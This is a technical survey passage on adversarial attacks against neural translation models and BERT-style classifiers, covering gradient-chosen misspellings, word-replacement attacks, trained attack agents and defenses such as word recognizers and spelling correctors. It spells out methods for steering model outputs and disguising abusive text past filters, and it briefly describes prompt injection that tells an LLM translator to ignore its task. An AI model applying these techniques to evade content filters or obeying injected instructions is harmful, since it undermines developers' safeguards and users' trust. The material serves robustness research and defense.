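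The model receives each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for every character in the alphabet. The list has a 1 in the place for the letter that is present and 0 everywhere else. Changing letter *a* to letter *b* therefore means adding a vector *v* that has −1 in the place for *a*, +1 in the place for *b* and 0 elsewhere. Let *J*(*x*, *y*) be the model's loss on source *x* and reference translation *y*, which is high when the model gives the reference a low probability. For the *j*-th letter of the *i*-th word, the gradient predicts that the change will raise the loss by about

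$$J(x+v,y)-J(x,y)\approx\nabla_xJ\cdot v=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

The −1 and the +1 each pick out one partial derivative, and every other term is zero.

Suppose the source contains the German word "gut" ("good"), and the derivatives of the loss at its last letter are 0.2 for t, 0.9 for r, 0.5 for h and −0.1 for z. Changing t to r should raise the loss by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and changing it to h should raise it by 0.3. Changing it to z should lower the loss by 0.3, which would make the translation slightly better. If the loss starts at 2.0, "gur" should bring it to 2.7. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the reference's probability, this edit halves that probability, from 13.5% to 6.7%.

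The same method covers other edits. Swapping two neighboring letters counts as two letter changes, so its estimate is the sum of two such differences. An insertion or deletion shifts every later letter in the word, and each shifted letter counts as a change.

This method is faster than testing every edit. A 60-letter sentence with a 50-character alphabet has 2,940 possible single-letter substitutions. Testing them all would require running the model once for each, while this method uses the gradient to rank them all after one forward and one backward pass.

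The ranking is only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small step and replacing a letter is a large one. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the approximation by making the most promising letter change in every word of the German test sentences and comparing the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means that both put the sentences in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. This is good enough to find promising edits, but the top-ranked edit may not be the most damaging one, so the attack gives only an upper bound on the model's worst-case quality.

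Ebrahimi and colleagues also ruled out edits that produce another word in the vocabulary. If "nacht" ("night") became "nackt" ("naked"), a model that put "naked" in the translation would be translating correctly.

### Combining edits and choosing a goal

An attacker can search for several edits in three ways. A one-shot attack uses a single set of gradients to pick the best edit for each word and makes all the edits at once. It is fast, but it ignores how the edits affect one another. A greedy search makes the best edit in the sentence, computes new gradients and repeats. It can still keep an early edit that looked best by itself but combines badly with later ones. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly edited sentences, five in these experiments. It ranks each possible next edit by the sentence's true loss so far plus the edit's estimated effect.

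The attacker's goal determines which loss to use. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the whole reference translation. A controlled attack aims to remove one word from the output, so it raises the loss on that word alone. An attacker could use it to delete "not" or "kidding", or a writer could use it to keep sensitive information from being translated. A targeted attack aims to replace the word with a chosen one, so it lowers the loss on the new word. Ebrahimi and colleagues used one-shot attacks for their untargeted tests, greedy search for controlled attacks and beam search for targeted ones. In the controlled and targeted tests, the attacker could change up to 20% of the characters.

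An attacker could remove a word by turning the whole translation into gibberish, so Ebrahimi and colleagues required the rest to survive. Let *T* be the original translation, *T*<sub>adv</sub> the translation after the attack and *T*<sub>p</sub> a perfect result, in which only the chosen word has changed. An attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T,T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T,T_p)}\geq\alpha$$

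A higher threshold α allows less damage to the other words.

In one targeted attack, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed the translation's description of a man from "therapist" to "psychopath". The rest of that translation was poor even before the attack, with "wizard maker" for "Geigenbauer" ("violin maker"). In another attack, misspelling "Feministin" as "FbeminisMin" changed "a safe feminist" to "a safe ruin" and left the other words intact. These misspellings are much stranger than ordinary typos, and a reader might struggle with some of them.

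### Chosen edits against random ones

In the untargeted test, the search and a program that chose edits at random each made one edit in every word they could change. The table gives the BLEU scores after these edits. On clean text, with a slightly more thorough method of generating output, the models scored 37.5 for French, 31.8 for German and 26.4 for Czech.

| Edit | French, random | French, chosen | German, random | German, chosen | Czech, random | Czech, chosen |
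|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter change | 6.98 | 4.27 | 6.87 | 4.50 | 6.09 | 4.31 |
| Insertion | 4.85 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 3.91 | 5.86 | 4.66 |
| Deletion | 5.86 | 4.99 | 5.73 | 5.63 | 6.62 | 6.30 |
| Swap | 5.20 | 4.87 | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.82 | 6.05 |

The search had a clear advantage over random edits only with letter changes, where it could choose from the whole alphabet. In German, BLEU fell to 3.91 with chosen insertions and 4.31 with random ones, and random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones in both German and Czech.

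Choosing edits may still be useful. With an error in every word, random edits had already destroyed most of the translation, so chosen edits could do little more damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that untargeted damage is a poor way to compare attacks on such a fragile system.

The difference is much larger in the controlled attack, which tries to remove a chosen word from the translation. When translating from German, the search took 1.9 character changes on average and random editing took 6.5. The averages were 1.9 and 7.7 for French, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. They cover only successful attempts, and random editing failed more often, so they probably understate the difference. The search also ran the model about a quarter as many times as random editing, but computing gradients made the total running times similar.

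Part of this advantage may come from finding the right word to misspell. In all the published examples, the edits fall on the source word whose translation the attacker wants to remove. Random edits can fall anywhere in the sentence, so they may take several tries to hit that word. Confining random edits to the right word would show how much the choice of letters adds. The choice of word also mattered for the BERT classifier that Sun and colleagues attacked.

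Inserting a chosen word succeeded much less often than removing one, even when the new word was the one the model ranked second for that position, though the search still did much better than random editing. With the word ranked hundredth, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained models to resist such edits, which is relevant to whether models that tolerate ordinary errors also tolerate deliberately chosen ones.

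### Replacing words to control the output

Seq2Sick, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, replaces whole words instead of letters. Its goals are more ambitious: to make the output differ from the original translation at every position, or to make it contain one or more chosen keywords anywhere.

For the first goal, let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the word at position *t* of the original translation, and let *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>(*y*)</sup> be the model's score for putting word *y* there after the edits. The attack minimizes

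$$L=\sum_{t}\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{y\neq s_t}z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

If the original word scores 5 and the highest-scoring alternative scores 3, that position contributes 2. The contribution becomes negative once an alternative scores higher than the original, and the constant ε keeps the search from working further on a position where the alternative leads by a comfortable margin. The keyword version looks for the position where each keyword is closest to being the top-scoring word, skipping positions that another keyword has already taken.

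The search adjusts the source words' vectors, but most points between word vectors don't correspond to any word. When Cheng and colleagues finished the search before picking the nearest real words, the keyword attack failed on all 100 texts in a summarization test, so they returned to real words after every step instead. They also penalized the total distance the vectors moved, using a form of penalty that leaves most words unchanged.

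They tested the attack on 500 English image captions, with an average length of 11.5 words, and a model that translated them into German.

| Goal | Success | Source words changed |
|---|---|---|
| New word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The success rates are high, but 3.5 changes affect about 30% of an average caption, and the changed captions often mean something else. In one example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". The translation still contained "Wasser" ("water"), but in a different position, so the attack counted as a complete success. In another, the keywords were "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), and the search changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes", so a model that writes "Hund" has translated "dog" correctly.

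Cheng and colleagues checked whether the edits changed the meaning by running a sentiment classifier on 500 of the summarization texts, and only 2.2% changed sentiment. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because texts about different events can have the same sentiment. Cheng and colleagues also concluded that such models are more robust than image classifiers, partly because people can easily see a changed word. Visible changes make the attack less practical but don't make the model's output more reliable.

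### Whether the source keeps its meaning

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this objection into a test. An edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let *s*<sub>src</sub> be the similarity between the original and edited source, from 0 to 1. Let *q* and *q̂* be the scores of the translation against the reference before and after the edit. The relative loss is

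$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\max\Big(0,\frac{q-\hat q}{q}\Big)$$

and the attack succeeds if *s*<sub>src</sub> + *d*<sub>tgt</sub> is greater than 1, which means that the translation lost more than the source did. Suppose an edit lowers a translation's score from 60 to 45, a relative loss of 0.25. If the source similarity is 0.85, the sum is 1.10 and the attack succeeds. If the similarity is only 0.70, the sum is 0.95, and the damage to the source could account for the worse translation.

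The test depends on the measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed), then compared the ratings with three automatic scores. They chose chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, because it matched the ratings best. On French source sentences, its correlation with the ratings was 0.586, compared with 0.440 for METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms, and 0.415 for BLEU.

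They then used gradients to pick three words to replace in each sentence. In three separate attacks, the replacement could be any word in the vocabulary, one of the ten words with the most similar vectors, or a misspelling made by swapping inner letters. If no swap gave a string outside the vocabulary, the program repeated the word's last letter. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the attacks replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), "interrogez" ("interrogate") and "Puorquoi", respectively. The table gives results for two German–English transformers on a scale from 0 to 100, so a sum above 100 counts as a success.

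| Model and permitted edits | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, any word | 71.9 | 25.0 | 96.9 |
| Whole words, similar word | 77.9 | 20.0 | 97.9 |
| Whole words, letter swap | 86.0 | 23.2 | 109.2 |
| Subwords, any word | 71.5 | 25.1 | 96.6 |
| Subwords, similar word | 75.9 | 18.6 | 94.5 |
| Subwords, letter swap | 87.1 | 18.4 | 105.5 |

Replacing words freely damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source even more. Only letter swaps consistently damaged the translation more than the source across all the models and languages. Misspellings are therefore better evidence of a fault in the model than arbitrary word replacements, even when they lower the score less.

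Using chrF favors letter swaps, because a misspelled word keeps most of its character sequences while a synonym may keep none. METEOR scores for similarity to the original source were higher for similar-word substitutions than for letter swaps in Czech and German, though not in French. Among the letter-swap pairs alone, chrF's correlation with human ratings was only 0.383. chrF can also miss serious translation errors. After an attack on "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("This was in July 1969"), the output was "This is. in 1969", which omits the month, but the chrF score did not drop.

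Edits that change the meaning are also bad training material, because the edited source sentence no longer matches its translation. Michel and colleagues trained a whole-word German–English model only on sentences with arbitrary word replacements, and its chrF on clean text fell from 49.30 to 46.15. The model also lost slightly more than before under letter-swap attacks. Training on letter swaps left the clean score almost unchanged, at 48.85, and reduced the relative loss under attack from 24.9% to 17.2%.

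### Training a program to attack

Gradient search starts over for every sentence and needs a reference translation. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards for its actions. The agent goes through the source from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it with one that has a similar vector. A second network checks whether the edited source still matches the reference translation. The agent earns rewards as long as its edits pass this check, plus a final reward that depends on how far the BLEU score fell. The two networks train in turn, so the second learns to recognize the agent's latest edits.

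Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card. The trained agent needed only source text and produced edits much faster than gradient search. The table compares it with two other attacks on subword transformers, gradient search in the style of Michel and colleagues and the random character noise of Karpukhin and colleagues, both set to change 20% of the tokens. The numbers in parentheses are human ratings of how well the source kept its meaning, on the same scale from 0 to 5.

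| Languages | Clean BLEU | Random noise | Gradient search | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 44.1 | 34.4 (1.45) | 35.5 (3.88) | 35.5 (3.79) |
| English to German | 29.1 | 18.8 (2.39) | 18.3 (3.69) | 19.3 (3.79) |
| English to French | 34.7 | 24.0 (2.34) | 23.0 (3.74) | 21.3 (3.78) |

The agent did about as much damage as gradient search and preserved meaning about as well, so speed is its main advantage. Random noise also lowered BLEU by a similar amount, but Zou and colleagues do not count it as a valid attack because the raters found it changed the meaning much more.

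Automatic measures of meaning can disagree with those ratings. In the English tests, the sentences with random noise shared more character sequences with the originals than the other edited sentences did, but people rated them lowest. A few wrong letters can make a sentence hard to understand, especially when the noise includes deletions and substitutions as well as swaps of inner letters. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of choosing edits carefully, because the random program changed letters while the agent and the gradient search replaced tokens.

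The agent's best edits easily meet Michel and colleagues' criterion. In a Chinese sentence about a suspect in custody, the agent replaced one suffix for a person with another of the same meaning. The translation had correctly described "the persons involved in the case" as detained, but after the edit it described "the victim" as detained.

Edits chosen for one model often harmed another. An agent trained against an older recurrent model lowered the Chinese–English transformer's score to 33.1 BLEU, compared with 35.5 for the agent trained against the transformer itself. From English to German, the agent trained against the recurrent model did less damage, lowering the transformer's score to 24.2 BLEU instead of 19.3. These results suggest that the two models share some weaknesses, so an attacker may be able to prepare edits on one system and use them on another.

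Zou and colleagues also reversed the reward to search for edits that improve translations. The average score didn't improve, but some individual translations did. In one case, replacing a final full stop with a dash made the model include the name of the Chinese foreign minister, which it had left out.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have moved away from spelling. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, treat translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels. Their black-box method collects a model's outputs for 50 texts, groups both by meaning, and trains a small classifier to predict the group. It then looks for word edits that move a text toward the most distant group and tests the edited text on the real model. With a single query per text, the attack changed the labels given by several large language models,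 including GPT models, more than 40% of the time. They report that it also beat earlier attacks on translation.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gradient estimate as Ebrahimi and colleagues, but for tokens instead of letters. The gradients come from a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. A beam search with 50 candidates first makes the text hard to translate, and a second search makes it more fluent. This lowered the average xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. xCOMET is a relative of COMET, used here without reference translations. Scores fell by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash, a large language model from Google, and by 0.13 for NLLB, a dedicated translation model.

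The search doesn't preserve the source's meaning. It turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". This doesn't invalidate the lower scores, because xCOMET compares each translation with the edited source, not the original. But some edited sentences have no clear meaning to translate. In one, certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes. NLLB translated this as the methods not being helpful, which may be the best guess available. People rated the edited English much less grammatical than the original, at 2.4 out of 5 against 4.0, but their ratings of NLLB's translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. The result for Gemini shows that a search can still find text that a large language model translates less well, but not how such a model handles chosen misspellings.

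Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, kept the English more natural. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite sentences, rewarding rewrites that two dedicated translation models translated badly but that stayed grammatical and close to the original in meaning and length. The rewrites lowered the average COMET score from 0.63 to 0.48. With rewrites from the same Llama model before this training, the average was 0.64, although the prompt also asked for text that was harder to translate.

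Ten native German speakers rated the translations of the original sentences at 56.5 out of 100 and those of the rewrites at 41.3. The rewrites were only 2.6 points less grammatical and 7.1 points less natural than the originals, so bad English probably doesn't explain most of the drop in ratings. When training went on too long, the Llama model began to repeat itself, and the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in its output.

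Large language models are also open to an attack that doesn't damage the text. A model trained only to translate needs no instructions, but developers usually give a large language model a prompt containing both instructions and the source text. An attacker can therefore put instructions in the source text to override the developer's. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, test this with questions that begin with a command to ignore the translation task and answer the question instead.

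## One-character attacks on classifiers and word recognizers as a defense

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label. If the attacker may change only one letter of a short text, a program can try every permitted edit and find the worst case. Pruthi and colleagues ran such a search on classifiers of film reviews, then tested several defenses against it. They had in mind spammers who misspell words to get past filters and internet users who do the same to avoid automatic censorship.

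### Trying every edit

Each review was a single sentence, which the classifier had to label positive or negative. The search could swap two neighboring letters, drop a letter, add a letter or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of any word, and it had to leave stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words of fewer than four letters intact. Pruthi and colleagues took these limits from research on scrambled words so that people could still read the text.

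One review called a film "a triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" turned the label from positive to negative, as did changing "downbeat" to "dwnbeat".

When one edit is allowed, the program tries every possible edit until one changes the label. If none does, the classifier withstands every permitted edit to that review. Two edits allow too many combinations to test, an average of 5 million versions of each review according to Jones and colleagues, so Pruthi and colleagues used a greedy search. It keeps the single edit that most lowers the classifier's confidence, then tries every edit in the remaining words.

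As in the translation attacks, a greedy search can miss combinations that would succeed. Suppose edit A lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label from 95% to 60%, while edits B and C each lower it only to 70%. The search keeps A. If B and C together would change the label but nothing combined with A does, the search misses that pair and wrongly counts the review as safe. The two-edit scores below may therefore overstate the classifiers' robustness, but the one-edit scores are exact for the reviews tested.

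| Classifier's input | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |

A single edit cut BERT's accuracy in half, and two edits took it far below the 50% expected from guessing. To check that the edits hadn't changed the meaning, Pruthi and colleagues had people judge 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier. Of these, 48 had kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

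### Why models that read smaller units lost more

BERT was the best classifier on clean text, but under attack it did worse than a simple network that takes whole words as input. The other three classifiers were small recurrent networks, so they allow a fairer comparison of input units. With one edit, the word-level network lost 20.6 points and the character-level one lost 37.7.

This seems to contradict the translation experiments, in which models that read characters usually coped better with random errors. Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference by how many distinct inputs an attacker can give the model. For the word "beautiful", the rules permit 6 swaps and 7 deletions, but about 200 insertions, because any of 26 letters can go into any of 8 gaps. A word-level model replaces nearly all of these misspellings with the same unknown-word symbol, so the attacker can do little more than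 delete the word. BERT splits each misspelling into its own set of pieces, and one of those sets may lead it to the wrong label.

The damage from each type of edit fits this explanation. BERT's accuracy was 64.1% when the search was limited to letter swaps, 59.2% with drops, 54.3% with neighboring-key substitutions and 46.2% with insertions. Insertions alone did almost as much damage as all four types together.

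### Reading words as a first letter, a last letter and a bag

The main defense Pruthi and colleagues proposed is a word recognizer, a separate network that predicts the intended words before the text reaches the classifier. They based it on a design that imitates people's ability to read words with scrambled middle letters, from *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016).

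The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. For "University", these are U, y, and a count of two i's and one each of n, v, e, r, s and t. "Uinervtisy" has the same representation, so the network processes both identically. A recurrent layer then combines each word with its neighbors, and an output layer picks the most likely word from a fixed vocabulary of 10,000.

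Sakaguchi and colleagues damaged almost every word of more than three letters in news text and measured how many of them the network restored. They compared it with Enchant, a common spell checker, and with a charCNN trained on the same data.

| Damage to inner letters | Semi-character network | Enchant | charCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 99.0% | 57.2% | 17.2% |
| One deleted | 85.7% | 37.0% | 21.3% |
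| One added | 96.7% | 88.5% | 35.0% |

Deletions were hardest for the semi-character network because they remove information. "Place" without its l is "pace", and "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". Given the well-known text about Cambridge University, the network made one mistake, writing "research" for "researcher". The charCNN, which depends on letter order, produced "Cambridge Minority".

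Keeping the first and last letters separate makes the representation much less ambiguous, because few English words become identical to another when only the order of the inner letters is ignored. Sperduti and Moreo count 13,904 such word forms in the British National Corpus, about ten times as many, when the order of all the letters is ignored and pairs such as "silence" and "license" merge. The design may suit English better than languages such as Hebrew, in which letter swaps badly hurt people's reading.

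### What to do with an unknown word

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested only words in the network's vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues object that a recognizer could get a perfect score on such a test by knowing just a few words. An attacker can choose rare words, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. They therefore tried three ways of handling a word that the recognizer labels as unknown:

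- Pass-through leaves the word as it is, misspelled or not.
- The neutral-word version replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background version asks a second recognizer, trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

To train the recognizers, they randomly edited each eligible word, using one of the four permitted edit types, and had the network predict the original word. Training required no sentiment labels, so the same recognizer could be used with several classifiers.

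They compared this approach with three simpler defenses. Random augmentation, a form of noise training, adds a randomly edited copy of each training review. Adversarial training adds edited reviews that fool the current classifier, retrains it, and repeats until accuracy under attack stops rising. After the Deadline is an open-source spell corrector that uses context. The table shows BERT's accuracy with each defense when the search could use any of the four edits.

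| Defense | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Random augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, background | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Random augmentation made BERT slightly worse under attack. It helped a little against swaps, deletions and neighboring-key typos, but accuracy under insertions, the most damaging edits, fell from 46.2% to 43.6%. Adversarial training barely helped. Pruthi and colleagues report that both methods reached a low training error but didn't protect words that the model hadn't seen attacked during training.

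The neutral-word recognizer restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 2 points. With it, BERT scored 88.3% after one or two swaps, the same as on clean reviews, because swapping inner letters doesn't change the recognizer's input. The ordinary spell corrector did slightly better against neighboring-key errors, at 80.0% compared with 78.8%.

Adversarial training may have done poorly partly because of how Pruthi and colleagues did it. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues instead searched for new damaging edits throughout training and penalized the model for giving different answers to the clean and edited texts. Their search found a successful one-character attack on 64.0% of the reviews that a normally trained BERT labeled correctly. After the new training, it found one on 20.3% of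 those the model labeled correctly. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. These figures imply that accuracy under attack rose from about 33% to 69%. The method lowers clean accuracy more than a word recognizer does, and developers must repeat it for each classifier.

### Sensitivity

The background recognizer made the fewest mistakes, yet BERT was safer with the neutral-word version. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. Let *s'*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s'<sub>n</sub>* be the permitted edited versions of a sentence *s*. The recognizer *W* turns each version into a corrected sentence, and *V* turns that sentence into the units the classifier reads. The sensitivity is

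$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\ldots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

where #<sub>u</sub> counts the distinct results. A low value means that many misspellings lead to the same input, so an attacker has fewer options.

Suppose there are ten permitted misspellings of "beautiful". The main recognizer identifies seven of them and labels the other three unknown.

| Fallback | Output for the ten misspellings | Distinct inputs | Sensitivity |
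|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | "beautiful" seven times, three different misspellings | 4 | 40% |
| Background | "beautiful" eight times, "bountiful", "dutiful" | 3 | 30% |
| Neutral word | "beautiful" seven times, "a" three times | 2 | 20% |

The background version gets one more word right than the neutral-word version, but it gives the attacker two wrong words to try instead of one. If the classifier reads whole words, the three misspellings that pass through all become the unknown-word symbol, so pass-through yields two distinct inputs, the same number as the neutral-word version.

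To estimate sensitivity, Pruthi and colleagues picked a random word in each sentence and generated all its permitted misspellings. They measured word errors separately, after making one random edit in every eligible word.

| Fallback | Words wrong | Sensitivity for BERT | BERT, one edit | Sensitivity for word-level model | Word-level model, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
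| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |

The background recognizer had the lowest error rate but wasn't the safest choice for either classifier. The error rate is an average over random edits, whereas an attacker looks for the few edits on which the recognizer fails in a way that helps the attack. A recognizer can therefore have a lower error rate and still be easier to exploit.

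But sensitivity doesn't explain everything. For the classifier that reads both words and characters, pass-through was as safe as the neutral word with one edit (61.5%) and slightly safer with two (56.5% against 55.5%), even though pass-through should give an attacker far more options. Sensitivity also ignores how harmful each wrong output is. The word "a" carries no information about a film, so the neutral-word version may succeed partly because its mistakes are harmless. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of giving the attacker fewer options.

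Some of the differences are also small. The scores for BERT with a recognizer under all four types of edit are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 reviews. If so, the neutral word's lead over the background version is only four reviews. The neutral word beat the background version with all four kinds of classifier, which is more convincing evidence.

Sensitivity is also a poor guide for comparing types of edit. With the neutral word, it was 19.7% for deletions and 0.8% for insertions, yet BERT's accuracy was lower under insertions (78.0% against 81.1%). This is because a word allows many more insertions than deletions. For a word like "beautiful", 0.8% of about 200 insertions and 19.7% of 7 deletions both come to between one and two distinct inputs.

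### Damaged names and longer texts

The neutral word isn't the best choice for every task. Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT on deciding whether two sentences meant the same thing, using 200 pairs.

| Defense | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| Spell corrector | 89.9% | 75.8% | 61.6% |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

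Here the neutral word lowered the score on clean text by 5 points because the recognizer altered correctly spelled names. A positive film review is usually still positive without the director's name, but two sentences about different people don't mean the same thing. Jones and colleagues later found a similar drop when they put the neutral-word recognizer in front of BERT on six tasks. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 78.2%, and accuracy on one test of whether a sentence follows from another fell from 71.1% to 54.9%.

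All these tests are in English, and short reviews may be unusually easy to attack because one or two words often decide the label. Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, used an attack that needs less computation and could misspell up to ten words, with four attempts per word. It lowered an unprotected BERT's accuracy from 91.4% to 42.2% on the short reviews, but only from 88.0% to 60.6% on longer IMDb reviews. The exhaustive one-edit search took too much computation for them to run it on more than one model with the longer reviews.

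### Stronger attacks on the recognizer

The 75.0% figure applies to a single edit of a type the recognizer was trained on. When later researchers allowed more edits or other kinds, the protection shrank.

Jones and colleagues kept the first and last letters fixed but allowed one edit in every word, including replacement by any letter. Their search lowered the accuracy of BERT with the neutral-word recognizer to 53.2% on film reviews and to an average of 35.3% on the six tasks. Without the recognizer, the scores were 8.7% and 6.6%, so the defense still helped a great deal. But the search tried only a handful of misspellings per word, so the worst-case accuracy is probably much lower. Jones and colleagues proposed a different defense, robust encodings, for which they could calculate the worst case exactly.

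To test the recognizer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained it and allowed up to ten character changes per review. Under limits similar to the original ones, their attack succeeded on 70.3% of the reviews that the protected BERT had labeled correctly, compared with 96.7% for an unprotected BERT. They then removed one limit at a time.

| Limits on the attacker | Successful attacks on the protected BERT |
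|---|---|
| All five in place | 70.3% |
| May edit the same word twice | 74.1% |
| May edit words of fewer than four characters | 74.6% |
| May change last characters | 93.9% |
| May change first characters | 98.6% |
| May use characters other than lowercase English letters | 99.2% |
| None | 100.0% |

The recognizer relies on first and last letters, so changing them defeats it. With no limits, the attack needed an average of 1.28 changes per review with the recognizer and 1.47 without it. The recognizer may therefore make such attacks slightly easier, possibly because one unexpected character can make it replace a whole word.

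These changes can make a word harder to read, especially when they come at its beginning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker can accept losing one word if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. That is reasonable for film reviews, where much of the sentence may repeat the same judgment, but less so where the meaning depends on the damaged word alone.

Other errors also fall outside the recognizer's training. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, damaged 400 sentences in ways that included phonetic spelling, lookalike characters and missing spaces. They measured how well different programs restored the text, rather than how well a classifier handled it. The recognizer changed only the capital letter in "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass". Their method, which lists dictionary words with a similar spelling and uses BERT to judge which fit the context,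 produced "two large dogs rolling in the grass", close to the original "Two large dogs running in some grass". For most types of damage, the share of sentences it restored perfectly was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than for the recognizer or an ordinary spell checker. The recognizer also introduced the most errors into clean sentences.

People use many such tricks to disguise words. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 unusual spellings from 18 million sentences written online, among them "democRATs", "de-pres-sion" and "diiirty". When they used these spellings to disguise abusive comments, 71% to 82% of the attacks on an unprotected BERT succeeded, depending on the type of abuse. Only 7.1% of the disguises that an earlier attack program generated for offensive words appeared in 34 million real news comments. A defense that handles random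 inner-letter edits may therefore miss many of the disguises people use to get past filters.

### NeuSpell and the cost of false corrections

Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) followed up the word recognizer with *NeuSpell*, a toolkit of ten spelling correctors. Some combine the semi-character network with BERT or with ELMo, an older language model that also gives each word a vector based on its context. To train the correctors, they misspelled about 20% of the words in 1.6 million sentences, using lists of real misspellings and patterns in a search engine's logs.

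On essays and other writing by language learners, a semi-character network corrected 64.2% of the natural misspellings when trained on random edits and 76.0% when trained on the realistic mixture. The best corrector in the toolkit, a semi-character network with ELMo, reached 79.8%, while the common spell checker Aspell corrected 48.7%.

This corrector gave little extra protection against chosen edits. Jayanthi and colleagues retrained it on film reviews with random edits and compared it with the original pass-through recognizer. The table also includes the earlier scores for the neutral-word version. Each cell gives accuracy under one edit and under two edits.

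| Classifier's input | Original, pass-through | Original, neutral word | NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 63.2% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 54.0% | 64.0% / 58.0% |
| Characters | 51.6% / 39.8% | 55.2% / 48.4% | 51.5% / 41.0% |
| Words and characters | 61.5% / 56.5% | 61.5% / 55.5% | 64.0% / 54.5% |

For the character-level classifier, replacing unknown words with "a" worked better than the more advanced corrector. Because of the retraining on random edits, the experiment doesn't directly test whether skill at correcting natural misspellings protects against those chosen by an attacker. Jayanthi and colleagues also didn't test the corrector with BERT as the classifier.

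A corrector can also damage words that were right. In the learners' writing, 6.8% of the words were misspelled and 93.2% were correct. NeuSpell's BERT corrector fixed 79.1% of the misspellings, yet only 93.4% of the words were correct afterward, so it must have spoiled about 5.2 words in every 100 while fixing 5.4. The semi-character network with ELMo also fixed 5.4 words per 100 but spoiled only about 2.1.

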